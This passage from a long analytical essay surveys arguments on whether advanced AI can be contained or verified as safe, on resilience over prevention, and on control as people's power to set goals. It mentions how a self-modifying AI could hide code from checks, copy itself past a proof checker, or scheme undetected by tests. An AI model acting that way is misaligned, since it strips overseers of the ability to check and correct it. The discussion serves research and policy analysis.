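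Finally, a program can be contained without predicting, before it starts, whether it will cause harm. In Alfonseca and colleagues' scheme, the control strategy decides in advance whether to run R. A guard between the program and the world could instead let HaltHarm run T and then block the call to HarmHumans. This would contain the program perfectly without establishing whether T halts. Web browsers similarly run code from strangers without letting it read the user's files, although nobody can say in general whether that code will finish. Outside a proof, however, harmful actions aren't labelled, so the guard needs a way to recognise them.

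### Whether useful AI fits

Alfonseca and colleagues reject the suggestion that people should build only checkable programs. They say that a superintelligence would have powerful sensors and take the state of the world as its input, and that this seems unavoidable if people want help with epidemics, poverty or climate change. Formal verification has worked only for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains.

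CSER replies that such problems are not arbitrary, so an AI doesn't need to run arbitrary programs to solve them. Engineers could design it not to run them. As Alfonseca and colleagues themselves note, a person with paper and pencil can also carry out any computation. That doesn't make people unpredictable in principle, because they choose which computations to carry out.

CSER is right about the theorem. Present language models already come close to meeting Melo and colleagues' halting requirement, since they do a fixed amount of calculation for each piece of text they produce and developers can cap the number of pieces. If a model writes and runs other programs, its developers can put those in a sandbox with a time limit. But always halting does not make a model safe. The obstacles to a guarantee are defining harm and predicting effects in the world, which also limit the proposals for guaranteed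 safe AI. CSER concedes that complex programs can be unpredictable in practice even when they are predictable in principle. So useful general AI may well be possible within the limits the theorem sets, but nobody has yet built such an AI with a proof that it is harmless.

### Safety that has to last for ever

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, makes a much broader argument in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). He asks how humanity can remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence, and he puts the burden of proof on those who think this is possible. He says that computer scientists normally make sure a problem is solvable before they invest in solving it, and that nobody has done so for AI control. He concentrates on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because he expects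 technology to reach it eventually.

He also argues that control and safety conflict. His example is a self-driving car whose passenger tells it to stop. Under what he calls explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger wants a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it takes the passenger to the gym without waiting for an order, because it has concluded that a workout would be good for them. Yampolskiy infers that people can either keep control or let an AI control them, but that neither option provides both control and safety. The tradeoff is real but less stark than he suggests, because a car that pulls over onto the shoulder is reasonably safe and still obeys its passenger.

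Yampolskiy's more troubling argument is that a superintelligence would have to be controlled permanently. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) uses language models to extract his reasoning, and that of other guests, from Lex Fridman's podcast. He compares permanent control to a perpetual motion machine. He says it would be like writing the most complex software ever made without a single bug, then keeping it free of bugs for a hundred years or more while it learned, modified itself and dealt with malicious people. Formal verification never reaches complete certainty, he says, and a self-modifying system could store parts of its code elsewhere, where checks of the original would not cover them. He also argues that an existential failure would leave no chance to try again.

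The comparison with perpetual motion assumes that lasting control is impossible, which is what it is meant to show. A perpetual motion machine would break a law of physics, but no known law forbids lasting control. Koçak and colleagues classify the comparison's premise as a definition rather than a fact. Lasting safety also doesn't require zero risk. A constant risk of 1 percent a year makes failure almost certain eventually, but if the risk is 1 percent in the first year and halves every year after that, the total can never exceed 2 percent (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2). Yampolskiy would presumably answer that the risk will rise as AI becomes more capable, which may be right but is a forecast.

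A guarantee that covers only the original system may not hold once the AI modifies itself. In principle, overseers could install a new version only if it came with a proof that it kept the required property, and verify that proof with a checker the AI couldn't alter. If the first version had the property, every later version would have it too. But nobody can currently supply such a proof for a large neural network. The scheme also depends on containing the AI, because an AI that could copy itself to another computer could bypass the checker.

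Yampolskiy quotes an objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk and not an optimist. Yudkowsky argues that calling the problem impossible is a claim about every approach anyone will ever think of, so one success would refute it. Yampolskiy concludes that the problem is unsolvable, but writes in the same paper that its status isn't known with any degree of confidence. A Scientific American article nevertheless cites the paper as the reason that "we now know there is no solution". The lack of a proof that control is possible doesn't prove that it is impossible, but it does support the more modest conclusion that people who want to build a superintelligence should show how they would control it.

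### A chief executive at one-fiftieth speed

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, relies less on proof. In *Control Inversion* (2025), he argues that superintelligent AI would take power from people instead of giving them more. He says that for meaningful control, people must be able to understand the system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He argues that these requirements are essentially unattainable for a superintelligence because it would be a superior opponent and would think too fast and too deeply for people to follow, and because competition would undermine any controls they tried to use.

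He asks readers to imagine a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth of the company's speed, so that 50 working days pass in the company during her 8-hour day. If the company needs one decision from her on each of those days and each decision takes her an hour, she can make only 8 of the 50. Her staff must either wait for the other 42 or make them without her. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 435*, describes the company developing well-meaning ways to "route around" her. Nobody has to be disloyal for this to happen, so the argument applies even to an aligned AI. Yampolskiy similarly argues that if people and machines were combined into single entities, the human brain would become the bottleneck and people would eventually lose their part in decisions.

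Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, finds this "quite persuasive" and thinks such arguments are getting harder to rebut, because problems that Aguirre and others predicted have begun to appear in real systems. Those correct predictions make their forecasts more credible, but they don't establish that the same problems will become uncontrollable in more capable systems.

A slow executive can still have a good deal of control. She could set a budget that the company can't exceed, forbid whole categories of action, and reserve her 8 decisions for the most important matters. Company boards meet only a few times a year and can still dismiss the management. She could also order the staff to wait for her. Waiting slows the company down, though, and a rival whose executive lets the staff go ahead may take its customers. Much of the strength of Aguirre's argument about speed therefore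 comes from his argument about competition. If governments or companies could agree to make their AIs wait, they would lose time but not necessarily control.

Aguirre's five requirements are also more demanding than worst-case control. A system that nobody understands would fail his test, but it might still be unable to cause unacceptable harm if it can't get past its limits and people can always shut it down. He also accepts that control might be possible through formally verified systems, if developers took extreme care and expanded the systems' capabilities gradually. He thinks this would require a near-complete reversal of current priorities, so his conclusion depends on what companies and governments choose to do.

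### The cost of checking

Even if a check is possible in principle, it may take too long. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) argues that the computation needed to verify an AI's safety grows exponentially with its capability, just as society begins to demand near-perfect safety. Its main theorem on this point is that verifying perfect safety is coNP-complete.

Yao shows that deciding whether an AI is safe is coNP-complete when the possible inputs are finite. A problem is in the class coNP if a "no" answer always has evidence that a computer can check quickly, and it is coNP-complete if it is also at least as hard as every other problem in the class. Safety is in coNP because one harmful response proves that an AI is unsafe, though a "yes" answer may have no such quick proof. To show that safety is also coNP-complete, Yao starts from a logical formula and constructs an AI that is safe exactly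 when the formula is true for every combination of values of its variables. A fast safety checker could then decide whether any formula is always true, a problem for which nobody knows a fast general method. Trying every combination for 300 true-or-false variables would take about 2 × 10⁹⁰ attempts.

The theorem is about the hardest cases and doesn't show that typical cases are hard. Chip designers routinely use automatic solvers on formulas with many thousands of variables, and the solvers often finish quickly because they can exploit structure in the formulas. Yao replies that the worst case is the right one to consider for advanced AI, because a capable system looks for loopholes, it may behave well only during tests, and one failure could be catastrophic.

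This reply confuses the worst input with the worst system. An AI that seeks out loopholes gives its overseers a reason to worry about the worst input, but the theorem is about the system that is hardest to verify. Developers have some choice about which system they build, so they can choose one that is easy to check, unless only the hard ones are useful. Yao's own options include building systems that are safe by construction, along with limiting capability and accepting risk that nobody can rule out.

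Yao also claims that the result covers realistic safety targets, such as one failure in a billion decisions. But according to the paper, the hardness result holds only for error rates below a threshold that shrinks exponentially as m grows. If a single input out of 2ᵐ is harmful, the error rate is 2⁻ᵐ, which is below one in a billion when m is 30. For more complex systems, a target of one in a billion is above the threshold, so the theorem doesn't apply. Testers can check such a target by sampling. If about 3 billion randomly chosen inputs produce no failure, they can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below one in a billion. At 1,000 tests a second, this would take 35 days. Sampling wouldn't protect against an AI that recognises tests, but that problem is separate from the amount of computation required.

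According to another of Yao's theorems, safe AIs form a set of measure zero among all possible AIs, so random sampling would almost certainly never find one. In the paper's experiment, 186 of 50,000 randomly chosen simple policies (0.372 percent) met the safety threshold. But training is a directed search and often finds things that random sampling wouldn't.

coNP-completeness doesn't by itself imply that a problem takes exponential time, even in the worst case. Researchers usually reached that conclusion by assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, according to which 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, can't be solved in less than exponential time. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis with a machine-checked proof, which Lance Fortnow discusses in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Researchers can therefore no longer use the hypothesis to show that verification takes exponential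 time.

Verification could still take far too long, because running time can grow more slowly than an exponential and still become enormous. The table compares exponential growth with 2^(n/log₂ n), which grows more slowly, and with n³, which computer scientists would call efficient. The middle column is an illustration and isn't the running time of any particular algorithm.

| Size n | 2ⁿ steps | 2^(n/log₂ n) steps | n³ steps |
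|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 34,000 | 1 million |
| 1,000 | 1.1 × 10³⁰¹ | 1.6 × 10³⁰ | 1 billion |
| 10,000 | 2.0 × 10³⁰¹⁰ | 3.5 × 10²²⁶ | 1 trillion |

CoNP-complete problems have an efficient general solution if and only if P equals NP, which remains an open question. Most computer scientists have long expected that P does not equal NP. If they are right, no checker can be efficient on every case, though one might still be efficient on the systems people want to build.

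### Bounded risk and final errors

Sawsan Haider argues that complete control, meaning full predictability and total adherence to safety requirements, is unattainable, and that people should put their resources into something other than pursuing complete containment. Engineers usually build things without proof that they meet this standard, and hardly any technology in use does. Alfonseca and colleagues give the example of smartphones, on which people run billions of programs with no formal guarantee that none will start a nuclear war, yet are confident for all practical purposes that none will.

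But Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, and the usual reasons for accepting bounded risk are weaker in that case. Aviation became very safe over a century as engineers learned from fatal crashes. If the first serious failure of an AI were final, nobody could learn from it. Yampolskiy goes further and says that with existential risks, "there is no such thing as partial safety".

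Taken literally, this is wrong, because a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe is far better than an even chance. But the finality of a catastrophe makes a low estimate hard to justify. Airlines can estimate risk by counting past accidents, but someone who puts the risk from a new kind of AI at one in a million has to rely on models and tests that may be mistaken. If there is a 1 percent chance that the analysis is worthless, and the true risk would then be 10 percent, the overall risk is at least 0.1 percent, a thousand times the stated figure. Developers can reduce this uncertainty by starting with weaker systems, whose failures people can survive, but only if the lessons carry over to stronger ones.

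The remaining disagreement is largely about how fast AI will become more capable and whether people could recover from its failures. Koçak and colleagues compared Yampolskiy's reasoning with that of Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable, and they agree about the current state of the technology. But Yampolskiy expects no second chance after a failure, while LeCun expects gradual development in which countermeasures keep appearing, such as personal AI assistants that block manipulation by other AIs the way a filter blocks spam.

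## The case for resilience over prevention

LeCun expects people to keep developing countermeasures as AI advances. This assumes that society survives the failures that prompt those countermeasures. Advocates of resilience would make surviving such failures a central aim of policy.

Advocates of resilience argue that nobody knows much about what will cause the next failure. Prevention has to block every cause of harm, including causes nobody has thought of, whereas a defence that limits the damage can work whatever the cause. A hospital with paper charts and an offline copy of its patient records can keep treating people after a criminal encrypts its computers, an AI agent deletes the wrong files or a burst pipe floods the server room. Suppose the hospital faces 20 independent threats like these each year and has a 99 percent chance of stopping each one. Its chance of stopping all 20 is 0.99²⁰,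 or about 82 percent, so it will need the offline copy in about one year out of every five or six.

### Ecosystems and reactors

In *Resilience Engineering*, Hollnagel traces the word "resilience" to descriptions of timber that could take a sudden load without breaking. In 1973 the ecologist C. S. Holling used it for an ecosystem's ability to absorb changes and still exist. He contrasted this with stability, the ability to return to equilibrium.

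*Developing a Quantitative Resiliency Approach* (Paglioni, Troxell and colleagues, 2026) summarises Holling's later distinction between two kinds of resilience. Engineering resilience is how quickly a system returns to its one normal state. Ecological resilience is how large a disturbance a system with several possible stable states can absorb before it moves to a different one. For example, a clear lake can absorb fertiliser from nearby farms for years, then turn murky and stay murky even after the farms cut back.

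A simple equation shows how far the two can differ. Let x be a system's distance from its normal state, and suppose that

dx/dt = −r·x·(1 − x/b)

Let x be the system's distance from its normal state. The system returns to normal if x is below a threshold b, and moves further and further away if x is above it. The recovery rate r determines engineering resilience, and b is the ecological resilience. Suppose one system has r = 2 per day and b = 1, and another has r = 0.1 per day and b = 10. After a small shock, the first system recovers halfway in about 8 hours, while the second takes about a week. But a shock of size 2 pushes the first system permanently past its threshold, while the second still recovers.

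We can learn r by watching a system recover from small shocks, but we learn almost nothing about b. A company that quickly fixes minor AI incidents therefore hasn't shown that it could survive a major one.

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that combine complexity, which lets parts affect each other in ways nobody planned, with tight coupling, which lets a failure spread before anyone can step in. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a relief valve stuck open, but a light in the control room suggested that it had closed. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. Perrow warned that extra safeguards can make matters worse, because they add parts that can interact.

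Groups of AI agents that act within seconds on each other's output seem to have both features. Leveson is more hopeful than Perrow that designers can find dangerous interactions in advance, and her method searches for them. Perrow thought society should tolerate and improve some risky technologies but abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons, because their accidents could be catastrophic. His theory supports planning for accidents if society could recover from them, and otherwise supports not building the system.

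### Four meanings of one word

David Woods, a founder of resilience engineering, found that researchers were using "resilience" to mean different things. In *Four concepts for resilience* (2015), he sorted the uses into four groups. The table adapts short definitions from Permacomputing's *The Four Concepts Of Resilience* and adds a hospital example of each.

| Sense | Meaning | In a hospital |
|---|---|---|
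| Rebound | Returning to normal after a disruption | Staff restore the records from the offline copy |
| Robustness | Resisting known disruptions | The computers block the kinds of malware that engineers tested |
| Graceful extensibility | Stretching to cope with a surprise | The offline copy turns out to be corrupt, and staff rebuild the urgent records with help from pharmacies and family doctors |
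| Sustained adaptability | Staying able to adapt over a system's whole life | Managers keep spare staff and regular training through years of software changes |

Woods was classifying other people's uses of "resilience", so his including robustness doesn't mean he recommends that use. Many writers contrast resilience with robustness, as the study of highways and railways did. According to Psych Safety's *Resilience is a Verb*, a summary of Woods's later work, resilience is what people can still draw on when they meet a disturbance that nobody designed for. *The four cornerstones of resilience engineering* defines it more broadly, counting any system as resilient if it can adjust before, during or after a disturbance and keep performing as required.

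Woods notes in the highlights of *Four concepts for resilience* that each concept defines a different research agenda. The choice of concept also affects spending. A government that wants graceful extensibility, and not just protection against known attacks, has to pay for slack, such as reserve equipment and people with the authority to depart from the plan. Slack looks like waste in a normal year, and Psych Safety reports that organisations routinely cut it to become more efficient.

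The later senses are also harder to test. An inspector can check robustness against a list of disruptions, but the later senses involve surprises, which nobody can list in advance. Paglioni and colleagues point out that people can't see how well a system recovers until it has failed. They add that flexibility can make a system less reliable if it requires more interacting parts, which also worried Perrow. *Resilience in Trustworthy Wireless Systems* lists other drawbacks, including delay and worse performance in ordinary conditions.

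In AI, the meaning of "resilience" has become even looser. Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, heard from more than 50 experts, who couldn't entirely agree on a definition. A backup team took it to mean restoring a system after an AI agent had deleted something, while a governance team took it to mean evidence to show regulators.

### Changing society instead of the model

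*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) avoids some of this confusion by sorting interventions according to what they change. Some change which AI capabilities exist or who can use them. Adaptation takes the capabilities and their spread as given, and changes the rest of society so that those capabilities do less harm. The paper compares this distinction to the one in climate policy between cutting emissions and preparing for a warmer world.

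They expect the first approach to become less effective as advanced AI gets cheaper. By one estimate, the computing needed to train GPT-3, an early large language model, cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later a company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. Some developers also release models without safeguards, and removing safeguards from a downloaded model is cheap. Restrictions block good uses too. Withholding knowledge of virology from a model so that it can't help terrorists also stops it from helping medical students with the subject.

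Bernardi and colleagues divide the path to harm into five stages: a developer builds a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, that use causes initial harm, and the harm has wider effects. Adaptation acts on the last three stages. Avoidance makes the dangerous use harder or more expensive, defence makes it less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the wider effects of the initial harm. Suppose criminals use AI to write emails that trick a company's staff into giving away passwords. The company can make staff contact details harder to find (avoidance), train staff to spot such emails (defence), and plant false documents among the real ones so that stolen files are worth less (remedy).

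Modest measures at each stage can greatly reduce losses because their effects multiply. If an industry faces 1,000 such attacks a year, 5 percent succeed and each success costs $200,000, the expected loss is 1,000 × 0.05 × $200,000 = $10 million. Halving all three numbers cuts the loss to $1.25 million. The real gain would probably be smaller, because criminals who find fewer easy targets may put more work into each attack.

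Two of the three kinds of adaptation act before any harm occurs, so in this version, choosing resilience over prevention largely means moving prevention from the model to its surroundings. Adaptation also overlaps with control. In one of the paper's worked examples, a society gradually hands its important decisions to AI. The suggested defences include requiring human approval for high-stakes decisions and auditing the AI's decisions before anyone acts on them. Many researchers would call both of these control. The suggested remedy is for government agencies to remove harmful AI decision-makers from critical roles, which works only if the agencies still have the power to do so.

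Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as society's capacity to adapt, which means repeatedly identifying risks, choosing responses, implementing them and measuring the results. The weakness of adaptation is that it can be slow. They note that societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood, and that AI may create problems faster than society can solve them. They call for adaptation as a complement to safeguards on models, which seems the right reading of their evidence that restrictions don't fully work. An imperfect restriction can still give people time to adapt.

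### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further and argue that policymakers should make resilience their central strategy. They expect AI to spread through society gradually, as electricity did, with people remaining in control. They reject nonproliferation, their term for policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as licences for developers or bans on open-weight models.

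They argue that nonproliferation is hard to enforce, because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and training costs keep falling. Governments would need ever harsher restrictions to get the same effect. Nonproliferation is also brittle, because if safety depends on keeping dangerous models in a few hands, a single leak can undo it. And if most products rely on the same few models, they share flaws, as computers running Microsoft Windows did when worms spread through them in the 2000s.

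Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a model often lacks the context to detect misuse. When asked to write a persuasive email, it can't distinguish a user who is selling shoes from one who is stealing passwords. A developer could make it refuse all such requests, which would block many honest users, or let criminals through. A filter on the recipient's side can check for suspicious links and senders, whether a person or an AI wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put the main defences against misuse "downstream" of the model, where attackers have to act. They would also give defenders powerful AI to find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers find them.

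Finally, they think nobody has a sound basis for estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe, so governments should prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if their assumptions prove wrong. They sort resilience measures into four groups:

- protecting the foundations of society, such as a free press
- building capacity, for example by hiring technical experts into government
- developing early warning systems and defences against known risks
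- making AI widely available, including through open models, and spreading regulation among several bodies

They call the first three groups "no regret" policies, but concede that the fourth might make a superintelligence harder to control, so it fails their own test. They still cautiously recommend it and want governments to be ready to change course. A change of course would come too late for open models that people had already downloaded.

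Kapoor and Narayanan defended the argument in a follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). They estimate that publicly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most, so restrictions can't gain more time than that. In the password thieves example, a restriction that stops 90 percent of attacks for six months saves $4.5 million once, while halving the three numbers saves $8.75 million every year. The restriction is worth more if defenders use the six months to prepare, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could help defenders do this.

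Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is software security. Programs that search for flaws automatically have outperformed unaided people for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders gained more from these programs than attackers did, partly because defenders had better access to the systems they were testing. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier transitions were painful and that, for a time, 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites. They don't expect this transition to be smooth by default either, and worry about schools, hospitals and power grids that lack good defences.

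The precedent is encouraging but incomplete, because the older tools mostly found flaws and left people to work out how to exploit them, while AI agents can do more of that work too. Finding a flaw first also helps a hospital only if someone installs the fix. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues describe the balance between attack and defence as uncertain, and cite a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology.

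The argument is weaker for an AI with aims of its own. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment speculative, and expect a system with poor judgement to fail at minor tasks long before anyone trusts it with major ones. Such failures would expose an AI that takes its orders too literally, but might not expose a scheming one. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem that better detection can address. They are right that many downstream defences work against any attacker, whether a criminal or a misaligned AI.

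A critical essay, *AI is not normal technology*, accepts that their policy conclusions may be correct, but for the opposite reason. If AI is abnormal, it is even more important that defences keep up with attackers. The case for building defences therefore holds whether or not AI is a normal technology, but the case against restricting access depends on AI being normal. If the next model were far more dangerous than the last, delaying access by a few months could matter a great deal.

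### Agents that had one property without the other

Much of this dispute would be pointless if robust systems were always resilient. In *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) tested whether the two properties go together. They trained groups of AI agents by trial and error to earn a shared reward in four simulated environments, where the agents controlled a pair of robotic hands, a swarm of drones, road traffic or the voltage of a power grid.

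The researchers used 13 types of disturbance. Six corrupted what the agents observed, six interfered with their actions, and one changed the environment, for instance by adding obstacles. The disturbances to observations and actions ranged from random noise to attacks that another AI had learned. They affected either all the agents weakly or one agent strongly.

They measured both properties by the total reward the agents could expect:

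Robustness = E[Σ γᵗrₜ] while the disturbance continues

Resilience = E[Σ γᵗrₜ] from the state in which the disturbance left the agents, with no further disturbance

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The researchers trained 34 versions of the software on 18 tasks, five times each, which produced 3,060 trained groups. They tested each group in 27 ways: once undisturbed, 13 times for robustness and 13 times for resilience, for a total of 82,620 experiments.

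Under mild disturbances, groups that did well in normal conditions were usually robust and resilient too. As the disturbances became more severe, performance in normal conditions predicted both properties less well. The correlation between severity and this decline was 0.85 for robustness and 0.76 for resilience. Robustness and resilience also seemed closely related at first, but Li and colleagues found only a small correlation between them under severe disturbances. They concluded that the two behave independently in those conditions and that researchers shouldn't treat them as interchangeable.

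A system can be resilient without being robust. In one case, two drones had to fly to separate targets while an attacker added small errors to their observations. The drones reached roughly the right places but couldn't hold their positions while the errors continued. Once the errors stopped, they recovered and reached their targets.

In the second case, two drones had to reach a shared target, and the researchers added more and larger obstacles. The drones were fairly robust, reaching the target with only minor collisions. The researchers then removed the disturbance and started the drones from where they had ended up, which was closer to the target than in the other tests. This should have been easier, but one drone accelerated too fast, overshot and had to turn back, and both struggled to settle. Li and colleagues think the drones mistook the new situation for a familiar one that needed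 a different response.

Robustness didn't carry over well between types of disturbance either. Agents that coped with interference in their actions could still fail when their observations were wrong. But designers could improve robustness and resilience together. Choosing better training settings for each task raised robustness by 35 percent and resilience by 60 percent on average. The researchers picked the settings using these same measures, so gains on new tasks would probably be smaller.

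These were small controllers in simulations, and the disturbance stopped at a planned point, so the results can't show how well a hospital or a government would recover from an AI failure. But they suggest that systems need practice in the unfamiliar states that follow a failure. Bernardi and colleagues recommend similar practice for cities, which could hold drills for restarting the power grid after an attack.

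### What is in place and what works

Most of the measures that people now propose for AI come from older emergencies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives these examples, among others:

| Threat | Measure during the shock | Measure afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Biological attack | Contact tracing and quarantine | Stockpiled vaccines and antibiotics |
| Cyberattack | Isolating infected parts of a network | Restoring systems from offline backups |
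| Faked media | Detecting and labelling fakes | Telling customers and the public what was false |

There is little evidence that resilience measures work against AI risks. Bengio and colleagues report that many are at an early stage or have not been systematically evaluated. Research on disasters, climate and health suggests that building resilience can reduce vulnerability and improve recovery, but how well this applies to AI probably depends on the measure. An offline backup restores deleted files whether a person or an AI deleted them. Training people to spot fakes is less dependable because the fakes keep improving. Bengio and colleagues similarly describe plans for responding to cyberattacks as relatively mature and software for detecting AI-generated content as still at an early stage.

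AI has already helped some defenders. Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that searches for unknown software flaws, reportedly stopped attackers from exploiting one in 2025. Successes like this don't show whether defenders are gaining on attackers overall.

A measure can also succeed without getting the larger system working again. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still late because road and rail delays kept airline staff from getting to work. Similarly, a hospital may restore its own computers while its pharmacy supplier is still offline.

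Researchers have begun to work on better measurement. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) would define an outcome, such as society's resilience to forecast shocks, identify the capacities that might affect it, and design ways to measure them. This could help governments find weak points, although a score based on forecast shocks may be a poor guide to unexpected ones. Incident reports would also help, and Amazon, Google, OpenAI and other developers have signed a European code that commits them to track serious incidents and report them to regulators. Casper and Mindermann want society to treat current AI cyberthreats as preparation for the next generation of them, but note that incident response is not yet fully implemented.

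### Who pays for it

The largest sum that people mention in this field is $25 billion from the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. On its website, the Foundation describes this as an initial commitment across two programmes, one for AI resilience and the other for life sciences and curing diseases. It doesn't state how much each will get. The sum is easy to misread as money for resilience alone, because Woollaston writes that the Foundation has committed $25 billion to societal resilience.

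The near-term sums are much smaller. OpenAI announced that the foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year across resilience, life sciences, jobs and community programmes. Zaremba writes in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants, about half of one percent of $25 billion. One of the programme's four areas is the safety of AI models themselves, including whether they follow human intentions, so some of this money will go to alignment. These sums are still a big increase for a non-profit that gave out $7.6 million in 2024, according to The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year*.

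Other funders have offered less. Bengio and colleagues list up to £4 million in grants from Britain's AI Security Institute and a $2 million fund from Microsoft and OpenAI. For comparison, private investors put $33.9 billion into generative AI in 2024.

Economists would expect this gap, because much of resilience is a public good. Suppose an early warning system costs $10 million and would save each of 100 companies $1 million. Together they would save $100 million, but no company will pay $10 million to save $1 million, and each would prefer the others to pay. Some resilience doesn't have this problem, such as when a company backs up its own files and gets most of the benefit itself. The shortage is likely to be worst for things that everybody shares, such as disease surveillance, and for organisations that can't afford protection, such as small hospitals.

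Governments can correct this with taxes, subsidies, purchasing rules or insurance requirements, but they have been slow to do so. Kapoor and Narayanan explain in the follow-up that resilience needs many agencies and organisations to act together, which the American federal government does badly, whereas the president can act alone to restrict a few companies. They answer that the country has to get better at ordinary policymaking anyway. That may be true, but until it does, a plan that depends on many competent institutions may protect people less than a cruder one that a government can carry out. Restrictions would also need competent enforcement for as long as they lasted.

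### Whether resilience excuses carelessness

If the public pays to strengthen hospitals and clean up after failures, AI companies may take less care over what they release. Kulveit feared that control might similarly make people too bold by preventing the smaller accidents. Kapoor and Narayanan count it as an advantage that resilience "does not impose costs on AI companies". A critic would object that the companies that create a risk would leave everyone else to pay for it.

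Suppose a company could spend $5 million on tests that would prevent $20 million of expected harm to other people. If it has to pay for a tenth of any harm, the tests save it only $2 million, so it skips them. Now suppose that public defences halve the harm. The tests would still prevent $10 million of harm, twice their cost, but they would save the company only $1 million, so resilience has further weakened its incentive to run them. If the company had to pay for all the harm, it would run the tests in both cases.

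The remedy is therefore to make companies pay for more of the harm they cause while still defending hospitals. Assigning liability is difficult, because victims may be unable to prove which AI system caused their loss. Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that strict liability rules would discourage useful technology. But their original essay's resilience measures include transparency requirements for developers, mandatory reporting of harmful incidents and protection for whistleblowers. These measures impose some costs on AI companies and make carelessness easier to detect. Bernardi and colleagues likewise ask companies to release advanced systems in stages and to let outsiders assess them first. A company that cites resilience as a reason to skip such steps leaves out part of what advocates of resilience propose.

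## Control as people's power to set and reach their goals

Some researchers think "control" should mean people's power to set and reach their goals, such as eating, getting medical care, settling disputes fairly and deciding how to live. On this view, restricting AI is only one way to protect that power. For example, if an AI agent deletes a hospital's records but the hospital can treat patients from an offline copy, it still controls what matters most to it, even if nobody has stopped the agent yet.

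The best argument for this view is that restricting an AI isn't enough for people to reach their goals, and often isn't necessary. Chin and colleagues point out that a farmer with a great harvest will stay hungry if he can't cook. Similarly, a company whose AI obeys every order may still fail if the orders are bad, or if its rivals' equally obedient AIs give it more work than it can handle. People also get what they want from many things they don't direct in detail, as when a shepherd with a good dog moves a flock without controlling each sheep.

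The view also applies to AI that already exists. Chin and colleagues argue that systems far below superintelligence can reduce people's control. If so, there is useful work to do before anyone resolves the disagreement between Yampolskiy's and LeCun's forecasts.

### Setting goals and reaching them

Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. Nobody controls whether they travel faster than light, because they can't. Nobody controls the sunrise either, because it will happen whatever they do. A lottery winner didn't control the draw, because buying a ticket doesn't reliably lead to winning.

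In Chin and colleagues' definition, how reliable success has to be depends on the circumstances and on whoever sets the goal. An engineer might want a machine to run 95 percent of the time, while an artist who wants to make good art can't give a figure.

They then list four requirements for being in control. The table adds a case that they discuss under each.

| Requirement | What it means | How AI can undermine it |
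|---|---|---|
| Goal-setting | People can choose goals, and change or drop them | A company lets an AI draft its strategy, and its official goals drift away from its values |
| A control loop | People can sense, decide and intervene | Police rely on faulty face recognition and arrest the wrong person |
| Requisite variety | They have enough capacity to deal with what happens | Klarna, a payments company, cut its customer service staff in favour of AI, then had to hire again when service got worse |
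| Goal alignment | The parts of an organisation don't work against its aims | Air Canada's chatbot promised a passenger a discount that company policy didn't allow |

Engineers would recognise the middle two requirements, but the main addition is goal-setting. A thermostat has a feedback loop and enough heating power, but a person picks the temperature, so on this account the person, not the thermostat, is in control.

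Control also depends on whose goal is in question, and at what level. The *Titanic* could have stayed afloat with four flooded compartments, but the iceberg opened five, and the crew lost control of the ship. With enough lifeboats and a prompt evacuation, they would probably still have got the passengers to New York, though later than planned. Much of safety engineering consists of preventing a loss of control at one level from causing a loss at the next.

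The requirements can conflict. If a delivery company dictates every turn, its drivers will follow its plan closely but won't be able to go round a closed road. Similarly, a hospital that tightens control over its AI until the system can't flag an unexpected drug interaction has less control over its patients' health.

### A court that can't keep up

People can lose control without any AI gaining it, for example in the courts. As Chin and colleagues describe the problem, AI makes fake evidence cheap to produce, while checking whether evidence is genuine remains expensive. The invented numbers below illustrate how quickly this can overwhelm a court.

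Suppose a court's experts have 400 hours a week to check videos and need 10 hours for each, so they can check 40 a week. Litigants used to submit 30 a week, all genuine, and the experts could check every one. Now some litigants use AI to make fakes, and the court receives 120 videos a week, 90 of them fake. If the experts pick 40 at random, they will on average check 30 fakes and 10 genuine videos, leaving 60 fakes and 20 genuine videos unchecked.

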